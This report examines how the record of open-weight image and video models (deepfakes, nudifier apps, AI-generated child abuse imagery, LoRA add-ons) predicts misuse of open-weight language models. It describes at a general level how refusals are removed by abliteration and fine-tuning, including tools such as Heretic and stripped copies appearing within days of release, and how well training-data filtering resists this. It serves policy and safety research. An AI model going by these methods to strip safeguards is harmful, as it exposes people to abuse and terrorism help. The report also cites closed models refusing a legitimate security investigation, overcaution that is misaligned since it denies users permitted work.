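# Where the record of open image, video and voice models fails as a guide to open-weight language models

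## Why would image and voice models be a guide to open language models?

A generative AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed request, into an output, such as a paragraph or a picture. A developer trains the model by running it on an enormous collection of text, images or sound and adjusting the weights until the outputs resemble the examples. After that, anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model.

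The developer can keep the file on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Under this closed release, the developer sees each request and can refuse it, suspend the user's account or change the model at any time. The developer can instead release an open-weight model by publishing the weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, credits open-weight models with significant benefits for research, access, transparency and reproducibility, and puts the best of them less than a year behind the best closed ones. But the developer of an open-weight model no longer oversees what people do with it.

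This matters most for safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful output. A developer can train a language model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs or outputs, or leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it (training-data filtering). Users can't reach an input or output filter that runs on a company's server, but they can delete one that ships with an open-weight model, because it is a few lines of code on their own machine.

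Users can also change the weights through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on. Hobbyists use it to teach a model a drawing style, but it works just as well for a particular person's face. According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), that takes 20 to 30 pictures, an ordinary home computer and as little as 15 minutes.

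Capable open-weight image models have been downloadable since 2022, and video and voice models followed later (together, "media models"). Much of the harm people have done with them is documented. The record for highly capable open-weight language models is much shorter, so people on both sides of the debate over open release look to media models to forecast what to expect from language models.

### Stable Diffusion and what followed

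People faked pictures before generative AI existed, so what matters is a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond closed models and older tools. The older tools were poor at making intimate fakes. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes two options available before 2022. A person could paste a face onto a body in Photoshop, which took time and skill, or use an early image generator, whose results were often easy to tell from photographs.

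Two releases in 2022 changed this. They are useful to compare because they came only four months apart and their developers made opposite choices about releasing the weights. In April OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which could produce roughly photorealistic images from a typed description, but kept the weights private. OpenAI also removed explicit pictures from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, checked the generated images, required registration and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got DALL-E 2 to produce some explicit images anyway, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

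In August the company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with open weights. It too had protections: a licence, a user agreement, a round of beta testing and a classifier to block explicit output. These were weak, because Stability AI had no practical way to enforce terms of use on people running the model at home, and anyone who downloaded the system could switch the classifier off. The company had also trained the 1.x versions on LAION-5B, a loosely curated collection of web images that contained a substantial amount of pornography and some child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

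Early misuse mostly targeted celebrities, because the model had been trained on many pictures of them. In September 2022, a method called DreamBooth made it possible to teach an image model a new face from three to five photographs. Pictures from a school yearbook or a social media account were now enough, so almost anyone with a photograph online could become a victim of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Enthusiasts fine-tuned the model on pornography and built simple interfaces, and others used this work to build dozens of "nudifier" apps that required no technical skill. Kamachee and colleagues cite the analysis firm Graphika, which counted 34 providers of NCII whose websites drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. They also cite the main American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, which received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000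 in 2024. The 2024 figure covers grooming guides and nudifier apps as well as images.

The most detailed counts of AI-generated CSAM come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit that works to find and remove such material online. IWF published *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* in 2023, fourteen months after Stable Diffusion's release. Its analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark web forum in one month, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*. They judged 11,108 of these worth examining. *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI-generated child sexual abuse images emerge* (Munoz Aroca, 2023) reports that 2,978 of those broke British law, and that 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them as real abuse images.

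That was a snapshot of a single forum. The IWF's ordinary casework was much smaller at first. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* lists 51 reports of AI material that the IWF acted on in 2023, and IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a 380% rise in such reports for 2024. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic images and videos for 2025, 14% more than the year before. The latest figure, from October 2026, is 6,310 criminal AI-generated images assessed by analysts in the first half of this year, 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). A British service that blocks intimate pictures of children from circulating had by then received 420 reports this year from children who believed someone had faked or manipulated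 an image of them, against 397 in all of 2025.

These numbers do not form a consistent series. The 2026 figure covers only still images, and the comparable figure for 2025 is a little over 4,500. If the 2025 total was 14% higher than the 2024 total, then 2024 had about 7,000 items, nearly all of them stills, and the number of stills must have fallen by about a third in 2025 before jumping in 2026. That assumes the IWF counted the same way in both years, which it may not have. I would guess from the figures alone that a change in what the analysts were looking at is more likely than a real fall and recovery.

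 Either way the counts are a floor, since they include only what analysts found and assessed.

The IWF's figures also do not show which models made the images, but Bengio and colleagues state that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM.

### Two opposite lessons

Some people conclude from this history that society coped. Four years after Stable Diffusion, AI-generated material is still a small share of the CSAM the IWF deals with. Police forces have made dozens of arrests in a single international case. The United States has a federal law against distributing intimate images without consent, and Britain has made it a crime to adapt a model to produce CSAM. Artists and researchers have also been able to use the open models. On this view, the warnings of 2022 were fair, but the result was bearable, and the result of the next open release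 probably will be too.

The other lesson is that abuse followed release. The protections failed at once, and within months of August 2022 communities were trading methods for getting around them. So the same thing will happen to a capable language model if it is published.

Both lessons fit the facts, and someone can hold both at once. They can believe that people will certainly misuse the next model and that the damage will be tolerable, because the first claim is about what users do to a model and the second is about what then happens in the world. ("Coped" is a judgement made from a distance. It means that institutions absorbed the harm, and the children in the pictures might disagree.) The problem comes when people apply either lesson to text models without checking whether the assumptions behind it still hold.

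The comparison depends on up to four conditions. People must download the new model, disable its safeguards, fine-tune it and share the results, as they did with the old one. The harm must be similar in kind and size, or past damage won't indicate how much to expect. Detection must work about as well as before. If misuse of the old models came to light but misuse of the new one would not, few reported incidents in the first year would be weaker evidence that the new model was doing little harm. The remedies must also be similar, because a society that coped by deleting pictures and arresting the people who made them has not learned how to handle harms it cannot delete.

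The two lessons do not need these conditions equally. Similar treatment is enough to predict that users will strip the safeguards from the next open model, but that prediction leaves open how bad the consequences will be. Predicting a tolerable outcome requires all four conditions.

### From image to video, where the precedent held

In at least one case, all four conditions were met and the forecast came true. In July 2024 the IWF warned that advances in AI would bring a rapid escalation in the scale, severity and sophistication of abuse imagery. AI video was then barely usable for this purpose. The first examples analysts saw, early that year, were existing pornographic films with a known victim's face laid over the performer's. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* describes the first fully synthetic one as "more a choppy succession of photos than a proper video". The IWF counted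 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

To explain the pattern, Kamachee and colleagues argue that misuse of open video models followed from choices by developers that had already caused problems with image models: training on explicit material, adding too few safeguards and publishing the weights. They studied the ten families of open-weight video models most downloaded in the autumn of 2025 from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. They searched six Reddit forums, the model-sharing site Civitai and an archive of Civitai's content, and compared each family's share of the sexually explicit results with its share of the rest.

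A few model families dominated. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 40% of the explicit results on Reddit and 16% of the others. Among models on Civitai and the archive, it accounted for 62% of the explicit ones and 41% of the others. The study lists three more families as disproportionately explicit in use, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, but each of them leans towards explicit content on one measure and away from it on at least one other. Among actual videos on Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of the explicit ones and 91% of the harmless ones, which suggests that people making pornography mostly chose the same model as everybody else. The study uses explicit content in general as a stand-in for non-consensual content, and covers only English-language sites.

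The stronger evidence that developers' choices matter comes from image models, where Stability AI unintentionally ran something close to an experiment. It filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, and users complained loudly. With SDXL, in July 2023, the company appears to have resumed training on such content, though it does not say so in its technical report. Kamachee and colleagues counted what Civitai held for each generation, and the last column below comes from dividing their figures.

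| Generation | Explicit training data | Search hits for explicit content | Explicit modified models | Ratio of explicit to other models | Other models (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Mostly left in | Over 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered out | 128 | 186 | 0.20 | About 900 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | Over 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 28,000 |

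The filtered generation has about 200 times fewer explicit models than the one before it, but also about 80 times fewer models of other kinds. Most of the gap therefore reflects how few people wanted to build on the filtered generation at all. Relative to its popularity, explicit use fell by a factor of about two and a half. How much of the drop the filter caused depends on why users left. If they left because of the filter, as some said on Reddit, the 200-fold drop is the fair measure of its effect. But others complained that the model was bad at celebrities and at artists' styles, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in architecture or taste may have contributed.

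The link to developers' choices is harder to establish for video models, because their developers disclosed so little. None of the ten developers described a staged release or any training to suppress explicit output. Alibaba described its data filtering in one sentence of Wan's technical report. The model's popularity for explicit content suggests that the filter was weak, but outsiders can't tell without more details. All ten developers were contacted, and only one replied, briefly. There is good evidence that users turned capable open video models to the same purpose as image models. The developers could plausibly have prevented much of this, but the evidence for that comes mostly from image models.

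Closed release does not always prevent misuse either. From late December 2025, people used the image editor in Grok, the closed system of Elon Musk's company xAI, on photographs of real people, and at the peak it produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. Unlike the developer of a released open model, xAI still controlled the system and could have tightened its restrictions.

The precedent carried over well from image to video because people treated the models in nearly the same way. The same users met on the same sites and used the same technique, LoRA, to make derivative models (modified copies that someone other than the developer shares). A safety filter in the code was also as easy to delete as before.

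Video also caused the same kind of harm as still images, to the same sorts of victims, though the harm got worse. The IWF placed 65% of the AI videos of 2025 in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos that were not AI-generated. Sound, including cloned voices of children, has since made the videos more realistic. But such a video, like a picture, injures the person it depicts and those around her, and the total harm grows with the number of videos. The move from stills to video did not enable a single user to do thousands of times more damage than before.

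Detection worked through the same channels. The output is itself illegal, so an analyst can identify the offence from the file alone, and a victim who comes across the file can report it. Realism makes it harder to tell whether a camera or a model produced the file, but not harder to recognise the file as abuse. IWF analysts can often tell that a model produced it only because they recognise the child and know that the event never took place. Material that a user makes at home and never shares goes undetected, but that was equally true of images.

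Harm from video can be repaired in much the same way as harm from pictures. Sites can take the video down, and the laws and police methods largely carry over. But in both cases, these measures don't recall the model itself. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users saved more than 5,000 of them and reuploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for months.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on the next video model are still useful even though Wan is already out. They compare the situation to digital piracy, where removing links to pirated films from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though the films remained available. Many of the people who make intimate fakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and an extra hour of work will deter a good number of them. The argument holds for images and video because the total harm adds up across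 very many users, most of them casual, so safeguards can reduce it without stopping the most determined user.

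## Are safeguards removed as quickly from language models as from image models?

Removing most safeguards from open-weight language models takes less than the hour of extra work that would deter casual users. Developers mostly rely on training the model to refuse requests after it has learned everything else, and people who have the weights can now undo this in minutes. Stable Diffusion's output filter was just as easy to remove, so the media record is a good guide here. It may be a poorer guide to training-data filtering, which did little to protect open image models but held up much better in at least one experiment on language models.

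It helps to have a measure of effort that works for both. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, propose one for image models, and nothing in it is specific to pictures. Suppose someone needs a time *t*₁ to modify a model and then a time *t*₂ to generate one output and check it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Call *Q* the smallest number of attempts that brings this chance up to the level the person wants, say 95%. The whole job then takes

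*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q*

and the model counts as secure against this person if the total is longer than anyone would spend, for instance 20 years. If one attempt in five succeeds, *Q* is 14, which for an image model means a few minutes of work.

A developer who keeps the weights private mostly has to worry about *Q*, because users can't modify the model unless the developer lets them. Once the weights are public, *t*₁ is whatever the easiest known method takes. Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that a safeguard on an open-weight model should aim to make modifying the model about as much work as training a new one from scratch. A safeguard that falls well short of this very high standard can still deter a teenager.

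### Filters and trained refusals

Stable Diffusion's safety checker was separate from the generator, so users could switch it off without altering the model. *Espresso* (2024), a study of ways to keep unwanted concepts out of generated images, notes that the checker's design is not public, but users don't need to know the design to switch the checker off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider such external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, whether it produces images or text.

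A language model's refusals look harder to remove. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, which adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate component to delete.

Safeguards are nearly as easy to remove from language models as from image models, because refusal training mainly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's existing capabilities. A little more training revives the capabilities that seem to have gone.

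Someone with the weights can exploit this by fine-tuning the model until it complies, much as hobbyists fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pornography, or by abliteration, which alters the weights directly so that the model no longer refuses. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, abliteration works because the patterns a model uses to identify harmful requests are in its weights, where a person can find and cancel them. Neither method has to teach the model anything about the forbidden subject, which is why both take few resources.

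Suppressed behaviour can come back by accident. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that the image model FLUX.1 put an artist's signature on a portrait only 3% of the time when the prompt asked for one. After fine-tuning on pictures that contained no signatures or text, the rate rose to 25%. The same study found that minimal fine-tuning could bring back nudity that an image model had avoided.

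O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar in language models. They trained some models to scramble their own internal processing of harmful material, a method called circuit breaking. The protection quickly stopped working when they then fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents may therefore weaken the safeguards by accident, and may not notice.

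Researchers have tried to build language models whose safeguards are harder to remove. They usually test these models by counting the fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, needed to remove the safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps, and often fewer. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight language models, some with extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found the defences largely unsuccessful. It also compared models from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, before and after the further training that follows their main training. The finished models seemed more resistant in one family and less resistant in the other, so there is no simple rule yet for predicting which models will resist longer.

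*Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (University of Waterloo, 2026), which appears to describe the same tests, reports that researchers could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 models. That total is weaker evidence than it seems, because some were base models, which have had little or no refusal training to defeat. But the evidence on the others supports the same conclusion.

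### How long it takes in practice

The best evidence on speed comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. In October 2026 it released the second edition of a benchmark that tests how language models respond to would-be terrorists. Its researchers tested 162 models and ranked 134, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*.

According to the Spanish-language technology site Enter.co, the researchers put more than 200 requests to each model, on subjects ranging from mass-casualty attacks to chemical weapons. They framed each request in three ways: the user openly declared terrorist intent, the request was part of a clandestine operation, or the user claimed to be a safety researcher. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) gives a total of 627 requests, which would fit 209 requests in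 three framings.

A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with more weight on more serious subjects. The test is strict, since one such answer in several hundred is enough to fail. 81 models failed, another 51 gave some useful advice, and only two passed, both from Anthropic.

Self-declared terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time, while self-declared researchers got one 16.9% of the time. In Creţu and colleagues' terms, claiming to be a researcher raises *r* at no cost, and it works on closed models too. CBS News reports that open-weight models with their refusals intact scored about as well as closed ones, though Enter.co reports that the closed ones did better on average.

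For open-weight models, it is more useful to compare a model with its own abliterated copy, which has had its refusals removed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 on the benchmark with its refusals intact and about 3 without them. Falcon3-7B, a small model from the Technology Innovation Institute, scored 99 and refused to help make a terrorist group's sham charity look legitimate, while an abliterated copy supplied 12 tactics for doing so. All 13 models stripped of their refusals failed the benchmark. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes the benchmark's first edition, in which two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

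The fall from 97 to 3 shows that nearly all of Llama's score depended on refusals that someone could remove. The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, and Tech Against Terrorism's report acknowledges that this differs from whether a person could act on the answer. A small model from 2024 may well agree to help but get the chemistry wrong.

The same report says that abliterated versions of popular open-weight models now appear online less than three days after release, compared with an average of more than 24 days in 2024. The second figure is a little less secure than the first, because it comes from Enter.co's summary of a *WIRED* article by reporters who saw the report before publication. Within a day of the release of a new Alibaba model, the researchers found versions of it advertised as abliterated.

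This delay includes the time it takes for someone to want the altered model, start work on it and put it online, as well as the time the work itself takes. The average would therefore fall as more people began altering models, even if the methods stayed the same. Probably more people have begun doing it and the methods have also become easier. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise and has become dramatically easier in recent months, while the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face has grown about tenfold since 2024. The average also presumably covers only models that somebody altered, so it can't show how many were left alone.

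Removing a language model's safeguards can take minutes. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* used freely available software to strip the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions on topics that the original had refused to discuss, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, which carried the story. The software's creator claimed he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

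Image models never had even a 24-day delay before their safeguards could be removed. Any user could switch off Stable Diffusion's checker on the first day, without waiting for someone else to publish an altered copy. Language models initially had a delay of a few weeks, but most of it has now disappeared.

Stable Diffusion and many small language models run on a home computer, but the largest open language models need more hardware than most people own. A company with that hardware can run them for its customers. In September 2026, SC Media's *Abliteration AI launches service for uncensored AI models* described a service that offers modified versions of large open models such as GLM-5.3 through a web browser. The company presents this as a tool for security professionals, who need to reproduce attacks to defend against them.

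That defence has some merit. Yacine Jernite, who leads work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful". When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face's servers, he said, advanced closed models refused to help investigate because they misclassified the work as an attempted exploit. The company used Chinese open-weight models instead. Refusals that block legitimate work give people a legitimate reason to remove them, so the first person to strip a new model may have a good reason, but everyone who downloads the result gets the same file, whatever their purpose.

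### Leaving material out of the training data

Training-data filtering is attractive because removing a model's refusals can't bring out knowledge the model never acquired. Stability AI tried filtering with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Each image in LAION-5B came with a score for how likely it was to be "not safe for work", and the company trained the model without the high-scoring ones. Creţu and colleagues cite later studies showing that the 2.x models could still generate sexually explicit pictures.

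Hobbyists built few explicit models on this version, but that is weak evidence that doing so was hard. Most had little reason to teach the new model what Stable Diffusion 1.x could already do. The few explicit models they did build suggest that those who tried could restore at least some of the missing ability.

Creţu and colleagues tested more directly whether removing children from an image model's training data works as a safeguard. Child-safety organisations recommend doing this whenever the data includes adult sexual content, because a model can combine two things that appear only separately in its training data. For ethical and legal reasons, the researchers used a harmless stand-in and tried to get pictures of a child wearing glasses from models trained on the filtered data.

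The best of more than 20 automated methods for filtering children out of training data found only 94% of them, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. With a filtered model, a user needed at most 12 prompts to get the intended picture with high probability, although the children looked at least six years older than those from an unfiltered model. After fine-tuning on 1,000 images of children, the filtered models required about as few prompts as the unfiltered ones, and the age gap shrank to two years.

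Fine-tuning could bring the concept back even when the researchers had removed every example, so a better filter would not have solved the problem. Methods for adapting an image model take less than an hour on cheaply rented hardware, so *t*₁ was small even with a perfect filter. The filter also made the models worse at harmless subjects such as playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out children give "no protection to open-weight models".

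O'Brien and colleagues got a very different result with text. They wanted a language model with little knowledge of the biology that might help someone make a weapon, so they filtered its training data in two stages. The first stage searched each document for terms from a list that they had used a language model to compile from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then checked the rest and rejected those that seemed to be about the hazardous topics, so a harmless article that mentioned pathogens could stay. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

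The researchers mostly relied on a cruder filter than this. In the main phase of training, they used the word list alone for both filtered versions of the model and dropped every document it flagged, 8.4% of the total. For one version they also used the classifier, but only in a shorter final phase. They chose to discard a good deal of harmless biology to miss less of the dangerous kind.

The researchers trained each model from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), including one on unfiltered data for comparison. They tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a harder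 format in which the model never sees the choices side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On subjects other than biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about those topics, for up to 10,000 steps. The models still scored low at the end, having lasted more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which had quickly undone circuit breaking, had no effect on them. Only one attack worked surprisingly well. It interfered with the models' internal activity while they answered, and it worked only on the multiple-choice version of the test. The researchers suspect that it improved the models' guessing.

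The contrast with images is real, but how much protection it gives depends on how far an attacker would go. Each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, or 34 processor-hours, which would cost something like a hundred dollars to rent at a few dollars an hour. The 305 million tokens were also only about one part in 1,800 of the model's training data. The experiment therefore stopped far short of the standard set by Creţu and colleagues, in which modifying a model costs as much as training a new one. A well-funded group could train for longer and on better material. Filtering did, however, prevent the safeguard from being undone in ten minutes for this model and this subject.

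An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well, so an attacker with the right papers can supply them. The researchers point out that someone who can find the papers could also read them without the model's help. That is true, but less reassuring if the person can't understand the papers and the model can explain them.

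Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely closed this gap, but none of the researchers' defences withstood the supplied passages combined with fine-tuning. The researchers also trained models on deliberately false biology, hoping that wrong information would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. This did no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

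### Visual concepts and bodies of expertise

Much of the gap between a thousand pictures and 305 million tokens probably comes from how much knowledge was missing. An image model trained without pictures of children can still draw faces, bodies, spectacles and light, so fine-tuning has to add only one concept, and each example shows most of it. A field such as virology consists of thousands of facts and techniques, and training the model on a paper about one of them may teach it little about the next. Someone restoring that knowledge has to collect the material. They also need to know the subject, or know someone who does, to check the result, whereas they could check a picture at a glance.

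If this is right, the protection depends on how broad the missing material is, and a language model should be as easy to re-teach as an image model when that material is narrow. The evidence so far is consistent with this. Casper and colleagues reviewed several studies and found that filtering out whole domains of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but filtering out niche scientific topics or simpler propensities, such as toxic language, does not. A niche topic is a small body of facts, and a few examples can convey a toxic tone, as they can a visual concept. So filtering would probably do as little against open language models that write abusive stories or harassment as it did against open image models.

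However, the two experiments were not matched, and they measured success differently. Creţu and colleagues counted the attempts needed to get one picture of the right kind, while O'Brien and colleagues measured average accuracy over hundreds of questions. A model that is wrong most of the time looks safe when judged by average accuracy, but a user who can recognise a right answer may need only one. Testing the same kind of model, with the same measure, on a narrow subject and a broad one would tell us more than any comparison between pictures and text.

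It is also unclear whether the result holds for larger models. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI studied worst-case fine-tuning of the company's gpt-oss models and, according to Casper and colleagues, found one implementation of filtering ineffective. The larger of those models has about 17 times as many parameters as the ones in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they may pick up more from whatever a filter misses, and they may infer some of the removed information from harmless material. But the filter may instead have been weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

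Another objection to filtering is that a model trained without dangerous material might fail to recognise when someone is using it for malicious purposes. Kawin Ethayarajh, of the University of Chicago's business school, raised this concern with the *Financial Times*, as The Irish Times reported. It matters more for closed models, because an open-weight model's ability to recognise malice is useful only while its refusals are in place, and someone will probably publish a copy of a popular model without them within a week of its release.

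Hacking is probably the hardest subject to filter. Biologists can name topics that matter for weapons but that most chatbot users will never ask about. Programming can't be divided this way, because finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. A developer could leave out published attack code, but a model that is good at programming would still contain much of the knowledge an attacker needs. A filter broad enough to remove that knowledge would also remove much of the model's ability to write and repair software. Users could respond as they did to Stable Diffusion 2.0, by choosing a model without the filter.

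## Do modified copies carry the harm in language models too?

Once someone has removed a model's safeguards and shared the result, nobody else needs to repeat the work. Modified copies of both image and language models have spread this way, often through the same websites. But a modified image model usually adds something, such as the face of a particular woman, while most uncensored language models only remove refusals. The number of modified copies is therefore a much poorer guide to harm for language models than for image models. The strongest open language models are also too large for a home computer, so for now most people who want a modified version have to run it on a company's computers.

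### One small file for each person

The original Stable Diffusion could draw a famous actress but not a particular schoolteacher. A LoRA add-on can teach it to draw the schoolteacher. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers, and a grid with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns holds 9 million of them. LoRA might train two thin grids, one of 3,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 3,000, and add their product to the original instead of changing all 9 million numbers directly. The thin grids hold 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many, which keeps the add-on small. Anyone who already has the base model can download the add-on and load it with the model.

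This is why the original release stopped being the right thing to study. A test of Stable Diffusion before its release would have shown, correctly, that it could not depict the schoolteacher. But someone with 20 photographs of her could then make an add-on that did so in 15 minutes. Users make tens of thousands of add-ons for a single base model, and its developer can't test them in advance.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant a photorealistic model of a real person. By December 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads, and 80% of the models also carried the LoRA tag. The first had appeared in November 2022, and users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Uploaders used the word "celebrity" loosely. More than 1,000 of the models carried an Instagram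 tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The researchers also labelled by hand 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads. They judged about 2,080 to be deepfake models, meaning those made to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of these depicted women. Deepfake models were 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. These shares are rough and probably too low, because the sample included only models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, and uploaders often name an add-on after just the person it depicts.

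None of this measures how many intimate images people made. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and only 77 were tagged "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. The researchers conclude that nobody can get figures on the images from the platforms, because people download the models and run them at home.

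Because so many of the files were on one website, a single company's decision affected most of them. Civitai attributed its May 2025 ban on content depicting real people to pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to a count by two researchers at the University of Zurich. Adding five months of uploads at the December rate to the total in *Deepfakes on Demand* gives a similar number, so the two counts support each other.

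The 5,000 or so models that users moved to Hugging Face were about a tenth of the total. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users gave them names such as "Test model" so that a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. Anyone who wanted one had to know about a separate index site. Private copies no doubt survive in larger numbers, but a teenager who doesn't know where to ask can't get them.

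### Counting altered language models

Altered language models have multiplied too. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR story on WXXI News. By late September it hosted more than 29,000 repositories (pages that each hold one project's files) advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News's account of a Tech Against Terrorism report.

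The 6,000 figure covers models altered by one technique, while the 29,000 figure covers any technique and probably includes many repackaged copies of the same model, so the difference between them does not measure one summer's growth. Some of the earlier tenfold rise also reflects people switching methods. Abliteration was new in 2024, and some of the people who now use it would previously have removed refusals by fine-tuning.

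The most informative count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and looked through the accounts of known producers. They then had a language model sort the 17,727 results. About 30% were false hits, which left 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 were original altered models. Another 8,164 were copies compressed to run on ordinary computers, and the rest were blends of several models or collections of training data. No human checked the sorting, so the exact proportions may be off. If the 29,000 repositories contained the same mix of false hits and copies, about 5,700 would be original altered models.

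Other counting methods give different totals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among about 700,000 on Hugging Face, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) told an audience that anyone could find about 7,000 by searching the site for "uncensored" or "abliterated".

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, the program that the *Financial Times* used to strip Llama 3.3, so he has a stake in how widely it is used. He told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times, according to The Irish Times. Data from 10a Labs suggest fewer models. In the months after Heretic's release, producers published about 338 original altered models a month, and a little over half came from Heretic. At that rate, people would have made around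 1,200 models with Heretic by May 2026. Weidmann's total may include repackaged copies, or models whose makers didn't record how they made them.

| Count | Period | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34,439 | November 2022 to December 2024 | Image models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity" | Hawkins and colleagues |
| 11,598 | To March 2025 | Uncensored language models on Hugging Face | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* |
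| 8,608 | To September 2025 | Repositories of language models with altered safeguards | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
| 12,360 | January 2024 to March 2026 | Repositories linked to safeguard removal, 3,471 of them original models | 10a Labs |
| Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Abliterated language models on Hugging Face | WXXI News |
| Over 3,500 | Late 2025 to May 2026 | Models made with Heretic, by its creator's account | The Irish Times |
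| Over 29,000 | September 2026 | Repositories that advertise a model as uncensored | CBS News |

### Downloads and uses

Thirteen million downloads could come from far fewer people. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files in each repository, according to its *Models Download Stats*, and the totals include repeated requests by the same user, according to its *Hub documentation*. A company whose machines fetch a new copy every time they start can add hundreds of downloads by itself. The totals also miss people who get the files privately or from other sites.

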